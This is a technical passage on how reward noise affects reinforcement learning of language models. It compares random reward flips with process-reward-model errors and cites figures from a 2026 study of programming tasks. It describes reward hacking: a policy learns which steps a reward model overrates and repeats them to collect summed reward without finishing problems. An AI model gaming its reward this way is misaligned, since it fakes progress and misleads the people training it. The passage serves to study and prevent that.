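The tolerance for random flips doesn't extend to PRM errors, because a policy can learn which steps a PRM overrates but can't learn to trigger random flips. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of programming tasks, Gupta and Joshi report that flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best results within two points of clean training. Flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered results by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

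The 30% and 70% figures don't apply to step labels either, because they count problems with a wrong reference answer, not steps with a wrong label. Learning a wrong answer to one problem rarely earns the policy reward on another, whereas a PRM that overrates a certain kind of step may do so in every problem. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with at most 81% accuracy made the policy worse and those with at least 92% improved it. Such thresholds are hard to apply to step judges, because a step judge's accuracy also depends on the base rate of wrong steps.

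The rule about the worst accepted mistake also applies to steps, and more strictly. A policy can repeat an overrated step many times in one solution, so if step rewards are summed, repeating even a correct step that adds nothing can earn more reward than finishing the problem. No study has established what average rate of step-label error is safe for reinforcement learning.
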